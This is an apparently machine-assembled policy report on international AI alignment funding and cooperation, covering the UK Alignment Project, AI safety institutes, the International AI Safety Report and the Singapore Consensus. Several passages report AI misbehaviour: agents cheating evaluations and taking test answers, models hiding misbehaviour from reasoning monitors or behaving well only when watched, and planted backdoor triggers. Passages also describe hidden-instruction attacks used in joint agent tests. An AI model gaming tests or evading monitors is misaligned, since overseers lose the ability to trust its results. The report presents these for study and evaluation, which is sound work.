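Bengio and Goldwasser have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In statements published by the AI Security Institute, Goldwasser and Lincoln each praised the project for seeking mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended. Some of the advisers have interests in the outcome. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Bengio founded an organisation that received one of the grants. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

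### The first 60 projects

Applicants from 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the funded applicants came from only eight countries.

The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. The average cash grant is probably lower, because the total seems to include compute. Without the £5 million in AWS credits, for example, it would be about £367,000. UK AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it had awarded over £27 million in the first round alone. The ministers' earlier announcement, in February, had left this unclear because it covered both the £27 million and a second round.

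If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, a reasonable guess for a university, an average grant would employ three people for eighteen months. The whole fund would employ 270 people full-time for one year, or 135 for two. The true number must be smaller because some of the money pays for computing, but the fund is still a substantial, if temporary, addition to a small field.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes Scientist AI, a system that one of the grants funds at LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation. LawZero wants the system to track where each piece of web text came from and how far to trust it, so that it learns to separate facts from opinions and picks up fewer bad habits from human writing. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language, so people can read the exchange. LawZero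 also trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own goals, as possible, because a system without goals has less reason to deceive anyone. However, the two components could exchange readable messages that don't reflect how either reached its conclusion.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs that creates. They are also studying "memory design", since a developer can design an AI system to forget things, which a company can't do with an employee. A model that kept no memory of past safety tests, for instance, might be worse at recognising the next one. Forgetting would also make the model less useful for long tasks, and the economists hope to provide a framework for weighing capability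 against safety.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach, and two models that perform equally well in training might behave differently afterwards. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If that holds at a useful scale, researchers might be able to work out how likely training is to reach an aligned solution, and then make one more likely. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. Developers would want those improvements even if they didn't care about alignment, so the grant may also advance capabilities.

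One of the Canadian grants pays Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, to estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure therefore needs about 3/*p* tests. A failure that occurs once in a million uses would require about three million tests, and a service that handled a billion requests a day would produce about a thousand such failures daily. Engineers and insurers have long used statistical methods for rare events, often estimating extreme cases from milder, more common ones. Jiang thinks people who evaluate language models use these methods too little.

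The other Canadian projects are also largely theoretical. Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether developers can rely on corrective training after a model has gone wrong, or whether they need something more fundamental. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at Toronto, will generate artificial data from particle physics. Because he knows exactly what produced the data, he can check whether a model has learned the underlying causes or only surface patterns. His project is basic research on how AI learns, and its value for alignment is indirect.

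*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, lists two more grants. Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a system misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe. He is also working with John Duchi and Ramesh Johari on what data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences.

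Results have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper from September, credits grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Midtraining comes between a model's first training on a huge body of text and the later training that turns it into an assistant. In alignment midtraining, developers use this stage to teach the model about good behaviour, in the hope that later lessons will carry over to unfamiliar situations. In March, OpenAI had published its own study of how far the technique generalises. Outside researchers were therefore examining a method that a leading developer was then considering, which is one of the most useful things such a fund can pay for. The researchers also used AI, under their supervision, to help devise and run the experiments, so the project's money may already buy somewhat more research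 than a count of salaries suggests.

It is too early to judge the fund by its publications. AISI announced the grants less than ten months ago, and projects can last for two years.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 ministers promised a second round for that summer, and in March AISI was still telling researchers on the project's website to expect one. By August, without giving a reason, AISI had replaced this with a notice that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It did expect to offer other academic grants.

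A shortage of money and a shortage of time among AISI's scientists are both plausible explanations, though neither has direct evidence behind it. OpenAI gave its money for the first round, and if that round used up all £27 million, a second would have needed new commitments from the backers. Monthly calls with each of sixty projects would take up much of the scientists' time, and another round would have added a new shortlist of applicants who each needed a sponsor.

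The existing grants continue, some probably into late 2027 or early 2028. But researchers who decided after February to move into alignment have no second round to apply to, and those already funded can't plan on a renewal. An alignment institute with permanent staff would not have this problem.

### A global effort or a grant fund

At the launch, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology wrote that the fund would expand "the global effort to tackle alignment", which implies that one already existed. It also wrote that Britain was uniquely placed to lead this effort. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, called international coordination "necessary". He is now at Resolution, another alignment programme.

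The Alignment Project is global in some respects. Three governments on three continents support the fund, and people in 42 countries applied to it. AISI can also pay researchers wherever they live, which many national science agencies can't easily do. Companies that compete with one another, including OpenAI and Anthropic, support the same pool of independent research.

City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted from the start that a voluntary coalition would be enough while private companies controlled access to the most powerful systems. AISI's testers had worked without direct access to those systems' weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or training data. The article also questioned how independent the project could be while relying heavily on corporate partners.

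The project's terms do little to address the concern about access. Grantees may receive cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, but no right to examine checkpoints or training data. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with four outside assessors does not cover the grantees.

OpenAI regards this as a sensible division of labour. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of compute, while independent teams can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that fit no company's plans. The argument suits OpenAI's interests, since the company would rather not open its models to outsiders, but it has merit. If the methods that developers now rely on stop working on more capable systems, the world will need ideas from outside those few companies. Van Roy, for example, can do his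 mathematics without access to any company's model.

Lack of access is therefore a serious objection to the experimental projects but a weak one to the theoretical ones, at least until researchers need to try a theory on a real system and depend on a developer's willingness to help. The backers have promised money and computing, but the project's terms do not require the backers to test or adopt a grantee's method.

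AISI can direct the fund's research to some extent. It helps shape proposals before approving them, talks to the teams every month and pays by results, which is closer supervision than many academics are used to. It could probably notice if two of its teams were duplicating work. But it has no say over the much larger programmes inside the companies that support it. Even within the fund, it mostly judges proposals one at a time. Applicants can earn credit for filling a gap in knowledge, but the published procedure has no step for recruiting someone to work on an important problem if nobody applies.

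The Alignment Project passes the tests of purpose and launch, and it passes the loose test of participation if Australia has contributed money, staff or compute as well as its name. It fails on scale because it has less than 5 per cent of the $1 billion needed to pass even the loose test. It also falls short on coordination because, although AISI has a shared agenda and distributes money, it does not allocate the work.

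## The international network of AI safety institutes

Several governments that back the Alignment Project also belong to a larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through its AI safety institute or a similar public body.

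Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed its founding document, the Seoul Statement, but neither became a member, and the last spot went to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members first met in San Francisco that November. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the United States was the first chair, and the agenda covered testing models, assessing their risks and managing AI-generated text, images and sound.

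The network launched with more than $11 million in funding, all for work on synthetic content. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the network would "drive alignment on" the scientific basis for safe AI, but by "alignment" it meant agreement among the members.

### The new name and the work behind it

The members adopted the network's current name after talks in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the group's long-term priorities. It does not mention a chair. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

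The new name describes the network's work better than the old one did, though politics may well explain the timing. Two of the three subjects in San Francisco were already forms of evaluation. The change probably reflects the members settling on the part of AI safety they could all agree on, rather than giving up some other programme.

The network's members have since committed to a shared focus on the science of evaluation, but have published no pledge of money or staff. In February 2026 they listed their points of agreement, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report how uncertain the results are, and take account of different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how to test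 a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, or on how much evaluators should disclose.

At a later meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), make results comparable and elicit a model's best performance. Individual institutes also wrote about the open questions. Canada's, for example, argues for disclosing as much as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The next guidance will focus on AI agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

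All of this is useful. None of it is research on how to build an aligned system.

### A joint test of AI agents

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes this second exercise. The third, from July 2025, tested AI agents and was the largest. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its full results.

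| Member | Main contributions to the third exercise |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran its main tests |
| United Kingdom | Led the cybersecurity work and ran tests |
| Australia | Ran cybersecurity tests; checked the English results |
| European Union | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| France | Supplied tasks; ran a variation on a different model |
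| South Korea | Ran variations on several models; checked the English results |
| Japan | Checked the English results; assessed the Japanese ones |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and assessed Kiswahili |
| Canada | Translated and assessed Farsi; helped analyse the cybersecurity results |
| United States | Took no part, although the cybersecurity work used code from its institute |

For the tests on fraud and leaks, the institutes first collected tasks in English, mostly from public benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks were designed for agents. Some tasks came from tests of chatbots, so the institutes changed requests like "how can I do this" to "do this for me". They also wrote simulated tools for the agents to use, so that nobody would be harmed if an agent committed fraud. They then translated the tasks and tools into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin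 Chinese and Telugu. Including English, there were 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. In others, the user wanted something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In a third group, nobody had malicious intent. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. To pass, it had to leave the password out or ask the user what to do.

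Singapore's institute ran the tasks on two models. The report identifies them only as A, a larger closed model, and B, a smaller model with open weights, which anyone could download. Two more models, C and D, judged whether each attempt was safe. People who read the language then judged the attempts themselves, with the models' results on a separate sheet to avoid influencing them.

Model A passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and Model B 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which used conversations instead of actions, some pass rates reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but even the best agent results were lower than those in the worst category of the earlier exercise.

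The differences between languages need more caution. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which for Model A's average and 156 tasks is about eight percentage points either way. Each model also had only one run per language. Model A's scores ranged from about 33 to 57 per cent, too wide a gap for chance alone to explain easily, but most of the smaller gaps mean little. Errors in translating the tools could account for some of the rest.

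A high score alone also could not show whether a model was safe or just incompetent. When an attacker had hidden an instruction in a file, both models did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought the models were simply worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The judges' results matter most for alignment, because developers who cannot check everything a model does will have to use other models for some of the checking. Model C disagreed with the human assessors on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23 to 41 per cent. When they disagreed, the models were usually too lenient. In one task the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

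In the cybersecurity tests, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time to study testing methods. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text that a model could process on a task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did affect the results for one of the two models. That model is Model E in the statistical analysis but Model F in the report's list of key findings, presumably by mistake. Either way, the report's advice to try out settings on each model before a full test still holds.

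### What changed afterwards

The exercise led directly to at least one further study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). The institutes of Singapore and South Korea had noticed that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so they tested this on 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. The network's later guidance also covers some of the same topics as the exercise, including model settings and debugging.

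The report does not name the models, which is reasonable for an exercise meant to improve testing methods. But the public cannot use the report to connect a failure to a product or to tell whether any developer fixed anything. The models are also now well over a year old.

The exercises also show how governments divide shared technical work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published role of every member in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running models in any of the exercises. Kenya went from assessing answers in the second exercise to writing tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks, and they were scored using Singapore's methods.

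Adan and colleagues see this as a problem of control, because a country that supplies tasks but cannot run them depends on others to learn what its own risks are. Canada's position complicates any explanation based on national wealth. The records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Running a research programme's experiments in a few places might simply be efficient. CERN concentrates its experiments in this way, but its member states jointly decide what the laboratory does. Adan and colleagues also found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

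### Budgets and the American institute

The US institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That puts the British budget at about $80 million. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, $10 million would pay for 40 people and $80 million for 320, with nothing left for computing. Comparable figures for the other members are hard to find. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly documented computing resources of its own.

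The United States, which has the most frontier developers, therefore has a much smaller public institute than Britain. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan that would have kept "safety" in the name. Within days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would instead become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted at the time that its main tasks had hardly changed, since it still tested models and worked with companies on voluntary standards.

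The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. So the name doesn't mean that the center works on superintelligence in the sense that alignment researchers use.

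NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells staff to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also tells them to assess the systems of foreign adversaries, protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and ensure that the United States dominates international standards. The list does not mention alignment, and a focus on demonstrable risks leaves little room for problems that will appear only in future systems. However, the center has studied AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem closely related to alignment.

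The center is also short of leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute now fills in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its safety assessments. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that politics will influence the center's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money, which is a reasonable hope given its budget of only $10 million.

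### How much of the work is alignment research

There seems to be no published breakdown of the institutes' spending between alignment research and evaluation, but the evidence strongly suggests that most of it goes to evaluation. The network's joint tests, points of consensus and guidance all concern evaluation, as does most of the American institute's mandate.

The clearest exceptions are national programmes. AISI runs the Alignment Project, with Canadian and Australian support, and the Canadian institute's research programme includes the four alignment grants that CIFAR administers. Dividing the project's £27 million by AISI's budget would not give the share AISI spends on alignment, because other backers supplied some of the money and the grants run over different periods.

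The two activities also overlap. A study of why machine judges miss unsafe behaviour could help someone design a better monitor, which AISI would count as alignment research. The third exercise measured how often the judges failed and gave common reasons, and one French variation tried different instructions for them. Nobody went on to train a better judge, which would have been the natural next step for a research programme, and this shows roughly how far the network's present work is from being one.

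### China and bilateral agreements

China is not a member, although it attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence" from the founding group, and it is still missing from the 2026 list. The United States and China do plan to share some testing methods directly. Meanwhile, the American center evaluates Chinese models independently. It did not need Z.ai's cooperation to evaluate GLM-5.2, which the company released in June 2026, because anyone can download the model's weights.

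Other arrangements exist alongside the network. In October 2026 OpenAI agreed to work with NASK, a Polish national research institute that has its own AI safety centre. They will look for ways to evaluate more capable systems, find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. Reuters did not report a sum of money. Poland belongs to the network only through the European Union, so the agreement gives NASK a direct link to a frontier developer that membership alone would not provide.

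Such deals are quick to make because only two parties have to agree on terms. They can also leave each institute with different access and obligations to the company. If OpenAI helped one institute find a weakness and Anthropic helped another, the two institutes might never compare their findings unless somebody had arranged it.

### The network as a base for joint research

The network already has much of what a joint research programme would otherwise take years to set up: technical staff, experience of running experiments together and at least some practice in dividing up a task. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building on this. It expects the institutes to branch out from testing into other safety research and perhaps to specialise, with one concentrating on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and another on biological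 risks. Specialising would also reduce duplication, which the Alignment Project can do little to prevent outside its own grants.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested that the network choose work that is urgent, suits the institutes' skills and gains from collaboration. Alignment research would gain from collaboration, and it is urgent if AISI's directors are right about the pace of progress. But it may not suit the institutes' skills. Testing a model and inventing a way to align one require overlapping but different expertise, so an institute with a few dozen evaluators couldn't easily switch to alignment research.

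Money is a bigger obstacle. The British and American institutes' budgets total about $90 million a year. If the two governments stopped testing models and spent all of it on alignment, they would need about eleven years to reach $1 billion. The network's published plans after Seoul are for more guidance on evaluation and do not include a research fund.

Political support is weakest in Washington. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in November. But a president who wants the United States to lead in AI could still support alignment research for that reason, since funding it imposes no rules on American companies. The other nine members can also work without the Americans, as they did in the third exercise. Britain, Canada and Australia could invite a few other members to fund a joint programme now, without needing the whole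 network's consent. They would run into difficulty later, when their researchers wanted to study the inside of an American company's model.

The network meets the loose test of participation, since at least three governments contribute staff, but not the strict one, because China is not a member. It meets neither the purpose test nor the scale test, and it has not launched an alignment programme. Its joint exercises show some of the coordination such a programme would need, but its members' shared agenda is about evaluation.

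## The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

China takes part in international work on AI safety, though it is not a member of the network of AI safety institutes. Its government is one of 29 that nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Chinese and American researchers worked together on the Singapore Consensus, a set of priorities for AI safety research. A United Nations panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026.

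| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit | A meeting in Singapore in 2025 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Participants | More than 100 experts, some of them government nominees | More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials | 40 experts |
| Purpose | To assess the evidence | To agree on research priorities | To assess the evidence |
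| Latest edition | February 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 (preliminary) |

An alignment effort would need this kind of agreement, because funders have to know which problems remain unsolved. But experts can agree on a list of problems without anyone having the money, staff or authority to work on them.

### How experts write the report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the Alignment Project, chairs it. AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026.

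A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by the 29 states, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the UN. Senior scientists, companies and civil society groups also comment. The writers have the final say on which comments to accept, so no government can veto a finding.

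The United States is not on the list of nominating governments. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and other American universities still helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers.

The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025, and some of its judgements are now dated. According to the report, AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to escape human control. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's agents had taken test answers from Hugging Face. The incident doesn't refute the report, which defines loss of control as having no clear way to regain it, but it suggests that a yearly report can fall behind. That concern had already led to an interim update in October 2025.

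### The reliability of alignment methods

Bengio and colleagues call alignment "an open scientific problem" and are unsure whether existing lines of research will be enough as systems become more capable. One reason is a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method developers use to make models helpful and harmless. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they liked. But people sometimes like wrong answers. In one experiment, this kind of training made models better at convincing people their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate.

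A model can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, collecting the coin and going to that spot had required the same behaviour, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's success which it had learned.

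Checking a model afterwards also has problems. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can catch misbehaviour, but if developers train a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, it may learn to hide what it is doing. Tools for examining a model's internal workings could in principle give stronger assurance, but they currently depend on assumptions that may not hold and seldom perform well enough for practical use.

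Bengio and colleagues therefore favour combining several safeguards. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If three independent safeguards each miss a tenth of harmful actions, together they miss one in a thousand. If the same problem can defeat all three, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects monitoring, together they could miss as many as one in ten.

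AISI's directors reached a similar conclusion in their November letter to the British prime minister. The two documents are not fully independent, since AISI staff work in the report's secretariat, but the institute doesn't control the report's content. Speaking for himself, Bengio is no more confident. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interviewer asked him whether researchers would solve alignment before AI transformed society, and he replied, "I really don't know."

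### Why the report makes no policy recommendations

The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments evidence and leave the decisions to them. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may commit itself to rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. Science can help estimate the dangers of either choice, but it can't settle how much risk a country should accept. On loss of control, for example, the report explains that keeping AI out of critical systems would reduce both the risk and the benefits, but it leaves open which matters more.

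Avoiding recommendations probably also helps keep so many governments involved, though this isn't a stated reason for avoiding them. The European Union and Britain disagree about regulation, but both can accept a description of how alignment methods fail.

The disadvantage is that the 220-page International AI Safety Report doesn't tell governments how much to spend on alignment or which project to support. Each section lists gaps in the evidence to guide future research, but the report leaves others to fill them. Bengio told Transformer that progress in managing the risks was too slow, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

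### Who agreed in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus gives researchers and funders more direction. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The eight-member planning committee included three professors from American universities and two from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from the competing companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Others came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several governments' AI safety institutes.

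None of the large Chinese AI companies appears on the 2025 list of contributors. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Neither list includes anyone from the US federal government. All the contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's support for a priority doesn't commit OpenAI to working on it.

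The planning committee wrote the first draft, using the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Participants then commented in several rounds. This is a good way to find out what a varied group can accept, but it tends to produce a long list because nobody objects to keeping a topic in. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the contributors do not all agree on how to rank the priorities.

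### The three research areas

The 2025 edition divides technical safety research into assessment, development and control. Assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. One proposal is a secure testing facility in which evaluators cannot see a model's weights and its developer cannot see the tests. The developer could then let outsiders test the model without fear of theft, and could not prepare it for particular questions. Engineers know that such facilities are possible, but they still have to build them and decide how much access each type of test requires.

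Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Most alignment research falls into this category. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, and then see whether a safety method finds it. Tegmark and colleagues compare this to testing a treatment on mice with an induced disease. This helps because researchers know which flaw the method should find, which they don't with an ordinary model. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

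Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it goes wrong. A simple example is a filter that checks a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. A more ambitious one is to use trusted, weaker AI systems to supervise a stronger, untrusted one. Tegmark and colleagues cite a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that guaranteeing safety generally requires a controller at least as complex as the system it controls. People supervising a much more capable system would not meet this requirement. Casper and Mindermann report that developers now use AI to oversee other AI, although nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned.

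### What rivals can share

Tegmark and colleagues argue that competing AI developers can still share some of their safety work, as Boeing and Airbus do when they cooperate on safety information and standards. Every AI developer gains if the others avoid a serious accident. Tegmark and colleagues suggest cooperating on risk thresholds, some kinds of testing, and ways to verify developers' claims. They are more cautious about sharing techniques for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, because these could help someone misuse it.

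The argument is convincing where a company loses almost nothing by sharing. Casper and Mindermann give the example of a common filter to remove biological weapons instructions and child abuse material from training data. Such a filter is easy to share, and no developer benefits from having that material in its data.

This argument is less convincing for alignment methods that give a company a commercial advantage. Some methods could also speed up the race. Casper and Mindermann warn that techniques for overseeing very capable systems may encourage developers to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. The comparison with aviation also leaves out the regulators. Boeing and Airbus don't have to depend on each other's goodwill, as AI developers mostly do, because governments investigate crashes, publish the findings and can ground an unsafe aircraft.

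### From priorities to research

The second edition, from July 2026, followed another two-day meeting in Singapore that May, with participants from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers preparing for incidents that other safeguards fail to prevent. It also gives more attention to models that detect when someone is testing them.

Casper and Mindermann hope the Consensus will "inform research funding", but it is unclear whether anyone has funded research because of it, assigned its priorities to particular teams or tracked who is working on them. The second edition does keep up with the science, since many of its sections begin by describing recent progress and remaining difficulties.

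Some existing grants match the priorities. For example, the 2025 edition calls for AI systems with very little agency, and the Alignment Project pays LawZero to develop one. This is weak evidence that the priorities influenced funding, because the planning committee drew on AISI's research agenda and included Bengio, who founded LawZero. AISI might well have funded the same project without the Singapore meeting.

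Tegmark and colleagues cite a survey that found too few researchers were studying models with planted flaws. An organisation responsible for carrying out the priorities would pay a team to do that work and check a year later whether the gap had closed.

Casper and Mindermann think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers lacked strong enough incentives to use them. A fully funded research programme would not create those incentives by itself.

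### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations, this fulfilled a commitment member states made in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that they serve until February 2029 and will report every year. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and its members serve in a personal capacity.

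The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented it just before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UNRIC's *AI explained* summarises the report's findings, including that companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology and that the world needs stronger independent evaluation.

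The panel covers much more than alignment. It assesses AI's benefits as well as its risks, including which countries and workers are likely to gain or lose. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the International AI Safety Report to risks from the most advanced systems partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. Bengio has a leading role in all three projects, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it might appear.

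### A comparison with climate science

Supporters often compare such bodies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. *UN Launches "IPCC for AI" to Bridge Global Divide and Scientific Consensus* (2026), a news article, describes the new UN panel as modelled on the IPCC. The IPCC assesses published research on climate change but does not conduct or commission any. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report do the same for AI research.

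National science agencies pay for most of the research that the IPCC assesses. The World Climate Research Programme, a separate body, coordinates some of it, including experiments in which laboratories around the world run the same scenarios on their own climate models. The AI safety institutes coordinate evaluation research in a similar way, on a small scale, through their joint tests. Alignment research has nothing comparable, although the Alignment Project coordinates its own grantees to some extent.

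Climate scientists also have far more public data. Anyone can study temperature records, whereas much of the evidence about how advanced models behave belongs to the companies that train them. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers have little information on how developers test their systems or how well their safeguards work. An assessment body can point out this gap but cannot make companies disclose the information.

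The International AI Safety Report passes the loose test of participation if the governments' nominees count as staff. It fails the strict test because the United States is not among the governments that nominated them. The Singapore Consensus provides a shared agenda, but the loose test of coordination also requires a body to allocate work, which it does not provide. None of the three projects passes the tests of purpose, scale or launch, because they exist to assess research or recommend it.

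## Alignment programmes run by one country, company or foundation

The largest sums for alignment research so far have come from sponsors acting alone or in pairs. In July 2026 one American foundation promised a single new organisation $160 million, more than four times what the Alignment Project had for all 60 of its grants. A sponsor acting alone can also end a programme without anyone else's agreement, as OpenAI did when it disbanded its first large alignment team.

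### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that depend on human supervision would stop working.

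The team planned to build an "automated alignment researcher", an AI system roughly as good at the job as a person, and run it on vast amounts of compute to do part of the research. First they had to align that system. They planned to train it with help from other AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of trouble inside the model. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether their methods caught the worst cases.

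Sutskever and Leike also defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. Those researchers could all be wrong, but people could at least recognise when this criterion had been met. Most proposals for an alignment project have no such criterion.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised alignment work 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years. The promise did not cover compute secured later, so if OpenAI's compute had grown tenfold by 2027, the full amount promised would have equalled 2 per cent of its total.

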